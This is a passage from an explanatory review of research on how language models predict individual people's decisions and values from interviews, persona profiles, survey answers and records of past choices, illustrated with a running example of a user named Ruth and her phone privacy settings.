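The auditor flagged only nine errors, 2% of the total, where the person's choice contradicted values they had stated. One would expect more misleading evidence if people had described their ideals to the interviewer and then chosen differently. Most of the evidence was too weak to contradict anything. In 287 of the 404 cases, it was a general disposition that bore only indirectly on the dilemma, and the person had explicitly discussed that kind of situation in only nine. Someone who says that loyalty matters to them might well give an unreliable friend another chance, but they haven't said how many. Ruth's statement about privacy and convenience likewise doesn't show how she would trade one off against the other. Most of these errors look like missing information about trade-offs, with few clear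 signs of hypocrisy or weak will.

Both auditors were language models, and no person checked their labels. A program confirmed that every quotation they relied on appeared in the transcripts, so the evidence was not invented, but the auditors could still have judged it poorly. A second auditor from OpenAI's GPT-6 family repeated the work and reached similar conclusions. It put 90.5% of errors in the first category, and the evidence it found without seeing the answers favoured the person's choice 34.3% of the time. In 81% of cases, the two auditors agreed on whether relevant evidence existed. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, although two language models could make the same mistakes about what people's stories reveal.

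### Traits and decisions

The same interviews revealed more about personality. Su and colleagues asked participants for their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme, and had GPT-5 guess it twice. One of the guesses was right for 32.6% of people with the ten main questions alone and for 54.3% with the follow-up questions included. The follow-up questions raised accuracy on the dilemmas only from 0.395 to 0.400.

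Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". Their evidence that interviews elicit traits is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 39 percentage points, and the follow-ups barely improved predictions (from 60.4% to 61.7%) of the Big Five, the set of traits most personality researchers prefer. The larger study, by Park and colleagues, is more convincing. Predicted Big Five scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's own scores when the model had the interview, compared with 0.73 when it had only demographics.

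It makes sense that an interview would reveal a person's traits better than it would predict their decisions, just as general attitudes predict the total of many acts better than any one act. A trait is a tendency across many situations, so every story the person tells gives a little evidence about it.

### How much of the error is idealisation?

In the 31 errors where GPT-5 misread relevant evidence, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, avoid conflict and meet every obligation. In the scenario of the friend who keeps cancelling, it predicted that people would talk things over and repair the friendship, but they chose to withdraw or set a limit. When obligations conflicted, it predicted that participants would look for a solution that satisfied everyone, but they settled for one practical option. In a legal case with too little evidence, it predicted that they would release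 the suspect and keep investigating, but they were more cautious or weighed the circumstances.

This is the study's clearest sign of a model taking people's ideals too literally, but it accounts for at most 6.8% of the errors. If GPT-5 had got all 31 right, its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions would have risen from 42% to 46%. Even this may be an overestimate, because the second auditor decided that in 39% of these cases the person had said nothing that distinguished between the options.

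But the same tendency could have caused other errors. When a transcript gives no guidance, the model has to rely on its assumptions about people, which may also be idealised. Su and colleagues did not sort the other 422 errors by whether the predicted answer was more principled than the real one, so the full effect of idealisation is unknown.

Models do not always make people look better than they are. In the economic games, Claude Opus 5.5 leaned towards the choices that earned the most money. Deng and colleagues found another distortion when they compared people's reasons for liking or disliking advertisements with the reasons their digital twins gave. A language model rated each explanation from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical). For advertisements sent by post, people averaged 1.31 and the twins 2.18. Correcting only for excessive virtue would leave these errors in place.

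### Adaptive questions

A good interviewer follows up on what people say, so researchers expected adaptive questions to reveal more than fixed ones. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned homeowners to one of two kinds of spoken interview about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them adaptive questions, while another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions on the same subjects. Those in the adaptive interviews said more (an average of 952 words, compared with 609) and covered more of the themes the researchers were interested in.

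The researchers then built a twin of each person from the interview, demographic facts and questionnaires about shopping habits. The twins predicted how the person would rate four advertisements and rank two sets of three marketing claims. Accuracy on the ratings was 0.743 with adaptive interviews and 0.742 with fixed questions, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means opposite ends of the scale. The rankings scored 0.345 and 0.344, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Twins that had only demographic facts scored slightly lower on both tasks.

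This study covered one expensive purchase, and it measured reactions to advertisements, not moral decisions. But the result held when Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of question within the same people. The 26 participants in their second group answered four fixed follow-up questions as well as the adaptive ones. Predictions scored 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

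Adaptive questions can even do harm. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people with known moral preferences and chose each question based on their earlier answers. This made learning more efficient when the answers contained small random errors, but could make it less efficient when the preferences themselves were very unstable. If Ruth gives an answer today that she would not give tomorrow, an interviewer who builds on it may spend the rest of the hour asking questions based on a mistaken view of her preferences.

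### Concrete questions about something else

The four fixed questions in the study by Su and colleagues were more concrete than most questions about values. One asked people to describe a situation where money, time or other people's expectations forced them to compromise on something they cared about, and to explain how they made the trade-off. Another asked them to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. These questions should have helped if the only problem with interviews were that people talk in abstractions.

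Adding the four fixed questions barely changed accuracy, which was 0.391 with the ten main questions alone and 0.394 with all fourteen. GPT-5 cited the answers to the fixed questions in 59% of its explanations, but its predictions were hardly more accurate when it did so than when it cited only the main interview (0.389 against 0.372). The comparison is imperfect because the fixed questions came after the dilemmas and drew somewhat shorter answers than the adaptive follow-ups. Still, there is no hint that a better design would have uncovered a large benefit.

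This result counts against the idea that concreteness is enough, but not against the principle of compatibility, because these questions did not match the dilemmas. A story about giving up a flat for lack of money is concrete, but it concerns a different act from confronting a friend or dividing a reward. Hearing about a compromise Ruth once made at work might be no more useful for her phone settings than hearing that she values privacy.

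Su and colleagues recommend asking about short scenarios with the same kind of trade-off as the decisions being predicted, though they have not tested this. Deng and colleagues tested a similar approach. When they told a twin how the person had responded to one advertisement and why, its accuracy in predicting the person's ratings of another advertisement of the same type rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a far larger gain than adaptive questions had produced. Doing the same with the marketing claims raised the score for rankings only from 0.35 to 0.37, which could be chance.

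Someone's rating of one advertisement shows how generous they are with high marks, and a twin can use that to predict their next rating without any information about their priorities. Ranking three claims involves trade-offs, so the twin needs information about which of several attractive things the person cares about most, and their ranking of different claims may not reveal this. When the researchers gave the twin the person's explanation of why they put one claim first in the ranking it was trying to predict, the score rose to 0.61, which was still imperfect.

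Questions can match decisions more closely when the subject is narrow. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then predict their judgments of new cases. The researchers compared three kinds of question that differed in how specific they were. Open-ended questions asked, for example, how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread. Yes-or-no questions added a circumstance, such as whether stealing is ethical if you could afford the bread but the shop is closed. The most specific kind described a whole situation for the person to judge.

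After any of these short conversations, GPT-4 gave more probability to people's actual judgments than it had with no information about them. An hour of questions about a person's life brought no such gain in predicting responses to the dilemmas used by Su and colleagues. The studies used different models and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what the principle of compatibility predicts, since every question in the bread study concerned the same act as the test cases and varied only the circumstances.

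However, no method was clearly best. Another group wrote a paragraph about when stealing bread is acceptable, and none of the three kinds of question did significantly better. Only 20 to 30 people used each method, so Li and colleagues could have missed a moderate advantage. People who write a paragraph have to think of the exceptions themselves. In another part of the study, about which email addresses a website should accept, one participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer could have found that exception with one question, but would have had to think of asking it.

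## Predicting answers from value scores and personal profiles

A questionnaire can measure someone's values in a few minutes, and the scores take up only a few lines of a prompt. Because everyone answers the same questions, researchers can measure how strongly a value is linked to people's other answers and check whether the link is equally strong in a language model's predictions. In the studies so far, it has been much stronger in models' predictions than in people's answers. Models rely most on whichever stated value sounds most like the question, even when that value predicts the person's answer poorly.

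### How far a profile determines the answer

Suchecki and Florès wrote a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. A persona is a description of a person for a language model to answer as. Each one listed the respondent's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 values, such as being rich, following rules and treating people equally. The ratings ran from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 of the survey's attitude questions as each respondent. Each question had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Neither model was among the strongest available when the researchers ran the study in October 2026.

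The central measure is how much of the variation in the answers the persona explains. The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts an answer from the 31 items in the persona, and tested it on respondents they had left out of the fitting. They did this separately for the human answers and for each model's. Variation here means variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. A model's answers may be more or less spread out than people's, so the researchers put every figure in units of the human variance on the same question:

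explained variance = share of the variance explained × (variance of the answers / variance of the human answers)

For example, one question asked whether the government should reduce differences in income. The formula explained 71.2% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, and those answers had 0.482 times the variance of people's answers. The explained variance was therefore 0.712 × 0.482 = 0.343 times the total variance of people's answers, compared with 0.092 when the formula predicted people's answers.

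The researchers also divided the explained part among the 31 items. The items overlap, so they used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the items to the formula in many orders and averages how much each one improves the fit. The table shows averages over all 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
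| Share of the explained part from personal values | 37.1% | 52.9% | 69.9% |
| Share from country | 32.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| Share from the other facts | 30.6% | 33.4% | 21.2% |

People with similar profiles often disagree, but their simulated counterparts mostly give similar answers. Variance exaggerates the difference somewhat because it uses squared distances. On a square-root scale, the personas moved the models' answers roughly 1.8 and 1.6 times as far as the same facts moved people's.

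Some of the unexplained variation in people's answers is noise, which no profile could predict. The survey asked each question only once, so its data do not show how much is noise. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that for people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini, more than three-quarters of the variation in their answers to a typical question would have to be noise, which seems very unlikely.

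The models relied heavily on the persona but predicted individuals poorly. Their answers correlated with those of the matched respondents at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while the regression, using the same 31 items, reached 0.44. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, Gemini would be right about 59% of the time when guessing which half of the scale a person falls in, GPT-5-mini about 58%, and the regression about 64%. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to thousands of other people's answers to the same question, but its result still shows that the personas contained useful information that the models missed or misused.

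### Equality and redistribution

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way of describing such errors, called the lens model. In this model, a judge infers something hidden from imperfect cues, as a doctor might infer an illness from a cough and a temperature. A cue's validity is how well it indicates the hidden thing, and its utilisation is how heavily the judge relies on it. Judges go wrong when they rely heavily on weak cues or ignore strong ones. Suchecki and Florès used the human answers to measure the validity of each item in the persona, and the models' answers to measure its utilisation.

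Among the real respondents, people's ratings of how much they resembled someone who wants equal treatment and opportunities for everyone only weakly predicted their views on redistribution. The best single predictor was the country they lived in. Ruth, for example, might say that such a person is very much like her but not want the government to reduce income differences. She may think equality means the same rules for everyone, distrust her government to spend the money well, or live in a country where taxes already reduce those differences a lot.

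| Views on reducing income differences | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the whole persona explains | 0.092 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Share of this from the equality rating | 14.1% | 47.6% | 67.0% |
| Variance from the equality rating | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.230 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The equality rating accounted for about 13 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and about 18 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Taking square roots again gives a ratio of about four for both models, which means their support for redistribution changed about four times as much with the rating as people's did.

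The rating is noisy too, which weakens its measured link with people's views. If half the variation in both the ratings and the answers were noise, the ratings would explain about 5% of the variance in people's answers once that noise was removed, still far less than they explain in the models' answers. The noise is also a reason for a model to rely less on the rating.

The models exaggerated only some differences between people. Suchecki and Florès compared each simulated answer with the regression's prediction for that respondent. When predicted support for redistribution rose by one point, Gemini's answers rose by 1.04 points and GPT-5-mini's by 0.91, close to the human pattern. But the reported correlations imply that, of Gemini's explained variance of 0.367, only about 0.13 followed that pattern, and of GPT-5-mini's 0.343, only about 0.10 did. Most of the rest was variation that the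 persona produced in the models but not in people, and the equality rating is the most likely source of much of it. Making all the answers less extreme would weaken the accurate part too, so a better correction would reduce the weight on the equality rating in particular.

The same thing happened on other questions where the persona included a similar-sounding value. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers. On whether children should learn obedience, the personas produced more variance in each model's answers than the human answers had in total. No value on the list closely resembles interest in politics, and on that question the models mostly gave the same answer for everyone. GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 89% of respondents, but only 33% of them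 chose it themselves.

Relying on a few values for many questions also makes a simulated person unusually coherent. Suchecki and Florès used the correlations among the 15 answers to calculate how many independent patterns it would take to produce them. They found nearly ten for people and about five for each model. Ruth might well support redistribution, oppose immigration and worry little about the climate, but a model is less likely to produce that combination.

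The models' average answer also favoured redistribution by nearly half a standard deviation more than the average human answer did. This bias affected everyone, so it doesn't show up in correlations, but a developer could correct it if people have already answered the question.

The prompt could explain part of the models' reliance on values. The researchers always put the value ratings immediately before the question. They also told the models to answer as "a consumer", an odd role for answering questions about religion and loyalty to leaders.

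### Hiding the strongest cues

A rating can correlate strongly with a model's answers without causing them, since other items in the persona may carry similar information. To test this, Suchecki and Florès took 1,000 of the personas and hid the three items that seemed to influence GPT-5-mini most on each question. For redistribution, these were the ratings for equal treatment, helping others and understanding different people. They deleted the three lines in one version and replaced the ratings with "not recorded" in another.

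The variance explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230 when the researchers deleted the lines and to 0.219 when they blanked out the ratings, so the shorter prompt can't be the main reason for the fall. The model had been using those items, since about 53% of answers changed when the lines were missing, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same thing again.

With the three strongest persona items deleted, the model relied more on the other 28. The share of variance they explained rose from 0.184 to 0.230. In an earlier run, the researchers hid only the strongest item, and the second-strongest became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting all three items also made the answers more uniform, with the most common answer to a question rising from 45% to 55% of the total.

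Suchecki and Florès interpret this as a failure to represent ignorance, because the model answers as firmly as before and gives no sign that information is missing. However, their prompt required the model to choose exactly one option and forbade explanation, so it had no way to express doubt. An experiment that allowed "don't know", or asked for the probability of each answer, would test this better. The substitution is still a concern for anyone building an assistant. If Ruth's profile contained nothing about privacy, a model could base her phone settings on her rating for following rules, and she would have no way of knowing.

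### Believing and sharing

Attitudes can mislead a model in the same way as values. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys in which people rated how accurate false claims were, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals," and how willing they were to share them. Various language models answered the same questions from profiles of the participants, which covered demographics, attitudes such as trust in science, media habits and the people they talked to. The models answered the belief and sharing questions in separate prompts.

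| Subject and country | Participants | Correlation between belief and sharing, people | Same correlation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, US | 486 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change, US | 377 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 708 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People who believe a claim are more willing to share it, but they also share to amuse friends or show which side they are on. In an earlier study that Choi and colleagues cite, participants shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. The models largely treated the decision to share as a question of belief alone.

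The profiles also made the simulated answers far too predictable. They explained 4% to 23% of the variance in people's answers, depending on the survey and question, but 58% to 87% in the simulated answers. Attitudes and habits accounted for most of this predictability. Information about the people a participant talked to helped predict the human answers, but removing it from the regression made little or no difference to predictions of the simulated ones. A model may more easily connect misinformation with low trust in science, a link researchers have often written about, than work out what a particular circle of friends implies.

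The size of these differences calls for some caution because Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before comparing them with people's. Averaging cancels out random variation in the models' answers but leaves it in the human ones, which makes the simulated answers look more predictable and belief and sharing look more closely connected. Averaging can't explain the differences entirely, since Suchecki and Florès found the same kind of excess in individual models' answers.

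"Sharing" here also means saying one would share. The outcomes in the European Social Survey study were attitudes and self-descriptions, and neither study recorded what people did. Values usually predict behavior less well than they predict attitudes, so a model that overstates the link between values and attitudes may overstate the link between values and behavior even more, though neither study tested this.

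### Giving the model five hundred answers

A profile of 31 items leaves out most of what makes a person distinctive, so more information might improve predictions. For the Twin-2K-500 dataset, over 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. Researchers can put all of a person's answers into a prompt to create a digital twin of that person.

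Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, politics, hiring by algorithm and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. The twins, built on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank people on each outcome.

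| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model with no information about the person has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Adding hundreds of the person's answers improved the correlation a little but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, they rank the two people correctly, but each is still off by one point. A correct ranking may be enough for a company deciding whom to send an offer, but not for an assistant choosing Ruth's settings.

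The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of twins given only demographic facts than to those of the real people. The twins therefore seem to have used personal information too little, whereas the simulated respondents in the European survey used it too much. But answers can vary too little overall and still follow the profile too closely, as GPT-5-mini's did. The kind of information may also matter. The short list of values often included one that resembled the question, and the models relied heavily on it. The new studies covered subjects that the 500 answers may not have touched, in which case a twin would have to rely on demographics. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

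The twins also idealised people somewhat. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they reported being more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. Their answers correlated less with people's on outcomes where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable. They also did better than the people they represented on questions with right answers, even though they had those people's reasoning test results.

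It isn't clear that better models would solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The highest correlation in any setup, 0.23, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 on its least random setting. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, and added a study of political partisans in which personal information should have been especially useful. Newer models and fuller profiles helped in some respects, but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

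### Whether any fixed profile could work

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that the fixed profile itself is the problem. A person may be careful and formal with colleagues and relaxed with friends, because each situation brings out a different identity with its own norms. The profile stays the same, so the model has to guess how the person changes from one situation to the next.

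Their argument concerns one part of behaviour, which Ruth can illustrate. Some people share their location more than others in general, and most people share it more readily when they are lost at night. Distrustful people may also have a typical way of reacting to each kind of app. After subtracting all of this, what remains is peculiar to Ruth. Perhaps she is unusually relaxed about taxi apps and unusually strict about health apps. Harry and Feng prove that the answers of a model with a fixed profile will have no correlation with this remainder, however detailed the profile and however capable the model, if two main assumptions hold:

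1. The profile contains no information about the person's remainder beyond what their demographics and general type already reveal.
2. The situations in which researchers observe the person reveal nothing about it either.

The first assumption suits a list of value scores. A model can't infer Ruth's exception for taxis from her high rating for security. But the assumption fails if her profile includes "shares her location with taxi apps, never with health apps". That sentence is the same in every situation, yet a model can use it to predict different behaviour in each. Harry and Feng accept that a profile built from someone's behaviour across situations would break the assumption, and that interview transcripts might. Their proof shows that a model can't reproduce what it has no information about, which is a good reason to doubt value scores but doesn't rule out every fixed profile.

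The second assumption holds when researchers assign situations at random, but it is doubtful when people choose their own, since someone who dislikes health apps will rarely use one.

Harry and Feng also consider what happens if a little information leaks through. They show that the covariance between the simulated and real remainders, a measure of how far they vary together, can't exceed:

4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

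M is the largest size a remainder can have, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts of information that leak through the profile and the situation. They take this to mean that a small leak allows only a small correlation, but the leak has to be tiny for the formula to be useful. If remainders never exceed one point on a rating scale and have a standard deviation of half a point, their covariance can't exceed 0.25, however much information leaks. The formula gives a stricter limit only if the total leak is below about a hundredth of a bit, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A long interview could easily reveal more than that.

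### Attempts to restore individual variation

Harry and Feng propose a different design, which stores several possible identities, such as a medical sceptic, and selects one to suit the person and the situation before the model answers. They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 against fixed personas, using three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users in different forums.

In the real posts, only about 1% of the variation in personality scores came from stable differences between people. The figure was 91% for fixed personas, 80% when the prompt also named the forum, and 29% for the new design. The new design came much closer to the real posts, but the comparison is uneven because software scored the real posts from their wording, while the model gave the simulated scores directly. If the software was unreliable, much of the apparent change from one real post to another would be error. No version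 captured how a particular person responded to a particular forum. The correlations were 0.03 for both kinds of fixed persona and below 0.01 for the new design, all too small for the test to tell apart.

The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the US, who each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Compared with the other advertisements, one about managing blood pressure appealed less to people who trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than to people in between. Harry and Feng checked whether each method predicted the direction of six such effects. Fixed personas got five right, but none after they added one sentence about the advertisement's theme to the prompt. The new design got two right, fewer than the three expected from guessing. Most of the studies here tried only a few forms of prompt, so their results might also depend on small changes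 in wording.

The new design probably failed because it lacked good enough information about the person, rather than because of its details. It selects an identity using stored facts about the person and the situation. If those facts don't show how Ruth differs from others of her type, selecting an identity can't add that information, so the proof against fixed personas also applies to this design.

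A simpler idea is to ask the model the same question several times and use the variation in its answers. Suchecki and Florès did this with 1,000 personas and GPT-5-mini. The variance between repeated answers was 0.098, only 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the profile doesn't explain. Making the model's answers more random would increase their variance, but the added variation would be unrelated to the person.

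Whether more variation is desirable depends on the purpose. Researchers who simulate a population want the simulated answers to vary as much as real ones. Suchecki and Florès suggest that future systems should first estimate the typical answer for a profile and then add realistic deviations from it. An assistant acting for Ruth should use only the typical answer unless it knows how she deviates from it. If it always gave the average answer of people with her profile, its mean squared error would be 0.808 in the units used above. If it gave the answer of a randomly chosen person with her profile, the error would double to 1.616, because that person's deviation from the average adds to hers.

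Human answers can help correct a model's errors in averages, but Wang and colleagues point out that they can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. If someone shuffled a set of perfectly realistic answers among the simulated people, the averages and spread would still be right, but each answer would reveal nothing about the person it was assigned to. An assistant could therefore pass a test of how well it reproduces a population and still have no useful information about Ruth.

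## Predicting from past choices

An assistant could learn from Ruth's past choices how she differs from other people with her profile. Her permission settings reflect trade-offs that a list of values leaves out. Such records usually predict similar decisions better than general descriptions of a person do, and a good summary can be almost as useful as the full record. But a record doesn't show why someone made a choice, and people often choose differently when they face the same options again.

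### Fitting weights to choices

Earlier, a single choice between two phone settings narrowed the range of weights Ruth might put on privacy, but only if we assume she always picks the setting she prefers. A logistic model doesn't need that assumption. It assigns each choice a probability, so one accidental tap doesn't rule out the right weights. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs.

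Let p again be the private option's lead on privacy and c the convenient option's lead on convenience. The probability that Ruth picks the private option is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × p − b × c))

a and b measure how strongly privacy and convenience affect her choices. When a × p equals b × c, the probability is 50%. Her weight on privacy, as defined earlier, is a / (a + b). Doubling both a and b leaves that weight unchanged but makes her choices more predictable, so their overall size measures how consistent she is. Fitting the model means finding the values of a and b that make her recorded choices most probable.

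Suppose Ruth has made ten choices between pairs like options A and B, where p is 0.3 and c is 0.6, and picked the private option three times. In ten other choices, p was 0.6 and c was 0.3, and she picked the private option eight times. With two kinds of pair and two unknowns, the best fit reproduces both proportions exactly. The formula implies that a × p − b × c equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so:

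0.3a − 0.6b = ln(3/7) = −0.85

0.6a − 0.3b = ln(8/2) = 1.39

The solution is a = 4.02 and b = 3.42, which puts her weight on privacy at 0.54. For a new pair where both leads are 0.5, the model predicts that she will pick the private option 57% of the time. If she had picked the private option four times instead of three in the first set, her estimated weight would have been 0.59, so the estimate is still quite uncertain after twenty choices.

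The formula can weigh only the features that someone has scored. If no one has scored advertisements, and the apps Ruth avoids because of them also tend to share more data, her dislike of advertisements will be counted as concern for privacy.

### The record or a description of it

Developers can put a list of past choices into a language model's prompt and let the model find the pattern, instead of fitting a formula. Such lists are long and hard to check. A description in words is shorter, and Ruth could read and correct it, but it must still contain the information that predicts her choices.

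In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the predictive information in a person's ratings is kept in a summary of their values. A language model read some of the person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, trained on other people's data, then predicted the person's remaining ratings from the description alone. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of the second model that received the original ratings, demographic facts or no information about the person. The four large datasets contained opinions on US issues, moral judgments, and ratings of hate speech and of toxic conversations.

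They measure how much extra information each input gives the model about the person's answers. For example, suppose a model with no information about a person assigns an average probability of 0.50 to the answers that person chose, and one that has seen the person's ratings assigns 0.60. The gain is log₂(0.60 / 0.50), or 0.26 bits. A description that keeps 70% of this gain provides 0.18 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57.

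The original ratings were the most informative input, and the best descriptions kept more than 70% of the ratings' usable information in each of the four datasets. Demographic facts usually added little, except in the opinion survey, where party affiliation predicted political opinions so well that demographics were more informative than the descriptions.

A model inferred the values in these descriptions from people's ratings. The people never described their own values, so the descriptions differ from the value scores that language models over-used in the persona studies. The result shows that words can carry much of the information in a set of judgments, but not whether the words Ruth would choose herself would do so.

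A description loses the least information when people differ in only a few ways. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into groups that each shared one description. For toxic conversations and opinions, eight descriptions predicted about as well as individual ones. They also helped with hate speech and moral judgments, but fell well short of individual descriptions there. The researchers can't tell whether those judgments are harder to group or whether their method missed the best groups.

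Results were similar in the privacy study by Fawaz and colleagues. A model drafted five profiles of each person, tested each profile on the answers it summarized, then kept the best and revised it in up to three rounds. On the smart-home survey, this cut the average prompt from 8,920 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) to 431, and the profiles predicted new answers about as well as the full list of answers did.

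Fawaz and colleagues also found that answers were easy to predict for people with firm rules, such as never sharing their location, because one line captures the rule, but hard to predict for people with particular exceptions. One person refused to let a partner see ride-sharing addresses but allowed it for almost everyone else in the household. A summary such as "comfortable sharing within the home" could be right about most requests for this person's data but wrong about the one that might matter most to them.

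Decisions with a trade-off were also harder to predict. The model was right about 50 of 54 people when asked whether an entertainment app may see a thermostat's history, but 47 of them had said this was unacceptable. It was right about 41 of 58 when asked whether a fitness app may see sleeping hours, where some people value the analysis and others find the data too private.

### When a summary costs accuracy

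Summaries did worse in a German study. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) used a long-running survey about work, housing, health, family and other parts of life to build digital twins of 500 people. They gave three open-weight models increasing amounts of each person's data, either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers, formatted as earlier turns in a conversation. Each model then answered 183 further questions from the survey, once with explicit reasoning and once without.

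The table shows averages across the six combinations of model and reasoning mode. As before, accuracy measures how close the twins' answers were to people's own, and the correlation measures how well they ranked people.

| Data about the person | Accuracy, summary | Accuracy, original answers | Correlation, summary | Correlation, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
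| Plus a quarter of the other answers | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Plus half | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Plus three-quarters | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plus all 728 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The original answers gave higher accuracy than the summaries at every level. Format seems to explain most of the gap better than lost detail does, because the gap was almost as large when there were only 38 demographic facts to summarize. A model given a person's earlier answers in full also gets examples of what an answer to this survey looks like.

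The models ranked people better from summaries than from the original answers when they had a quarter or half of the other answers, but the two inputs differed little at the other levels. Perhaps a summary brings out what is distinctive about someone when the record is incomplete. The original answers would still be the better input for choosing Ruth's exact settings.

More data helped, and adding questions at random worked about as well as starting with those that drew the most varied answers, which the researchers had expected to be the most informative. The gain from personal data was also much larger than in the study of digital twins by Peng and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions of a single survey at random, so most of the test questions were closely related to questions in the prompt. But many of the test questions were about facts of people's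 lives, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results may not carry over to difficult choices or to the strongest models.

### Records of a different kind of choice

The principle of compatibility applies to past behaviour as well as to attitudes. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* with three types of economic game. In one, people decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In another, three people bargain over assets without knowing what the assets are worth to the others. In the third, people request an amount of money under varying payoff rules.

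A language model read each player's record and scored it from 0 to 10 on features drawn from earlier research, but only where the record contained direct evidence. The researchers then tested which features improved simulations of other games of the same type, and used those that did to simulate games with new players and new rules. In all three types of game, a profile containing only the best feature predicted the spread of outcomes better than either no profile or general-purpose personas. Profiles with every feature had no clear advantage over it, and several features made predictions worse than using no profile.

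When Na and colleagues used profiles from one type of game to simulate play in another, the profiles helped unevenly, and some predictions were again worse than with no profile. A record of how people bargain can make a model worse at predicting how they share. The study compared groups of players, not individuals, so it doesn't show that one number is enough to describe Ruth. It does suggest that a developer should check which parts of a record help predict the decision at hand before putting all of it in the prompt.

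Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, found that subject matter had a similar effect. An A/B test shows two versions of a page or advertisement to different users and compares the results. Simulated users with profiles built from public shopping records correctly predicted which version would win more subscriptions in 18 of 20 tests from an online shop, while those with profiles built from film ratings were correct in 12. For clicks, the two groups were nearly equal, at 14 and 13 of 20. With so few tests, even the larger difference is uncertain.

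Records of behaviour also go out of date. Fawaz and colleagues built profiles from a 2014 survey of Americans and used them to predict the distribution of answers about privacy behaviour in 2023. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, profiles built from 2014 behaviour scored 0.68, compared with 0.78 for those built from 2023 behaviour. Profiles built from 2014 attitudes scored 0.81, no worse than the 0.74 for 2023 attitudes. Phones and apps changed a great deal in those nine years, while feelings about privacy may have changed less. The two surveys also asked different questions, and the study tested predictions of population averages rather than individuals' choices. Still, the result is a reason to keep Ruth's general statements even when her recent choices better predict her next one.

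### Choices with more than one explanation

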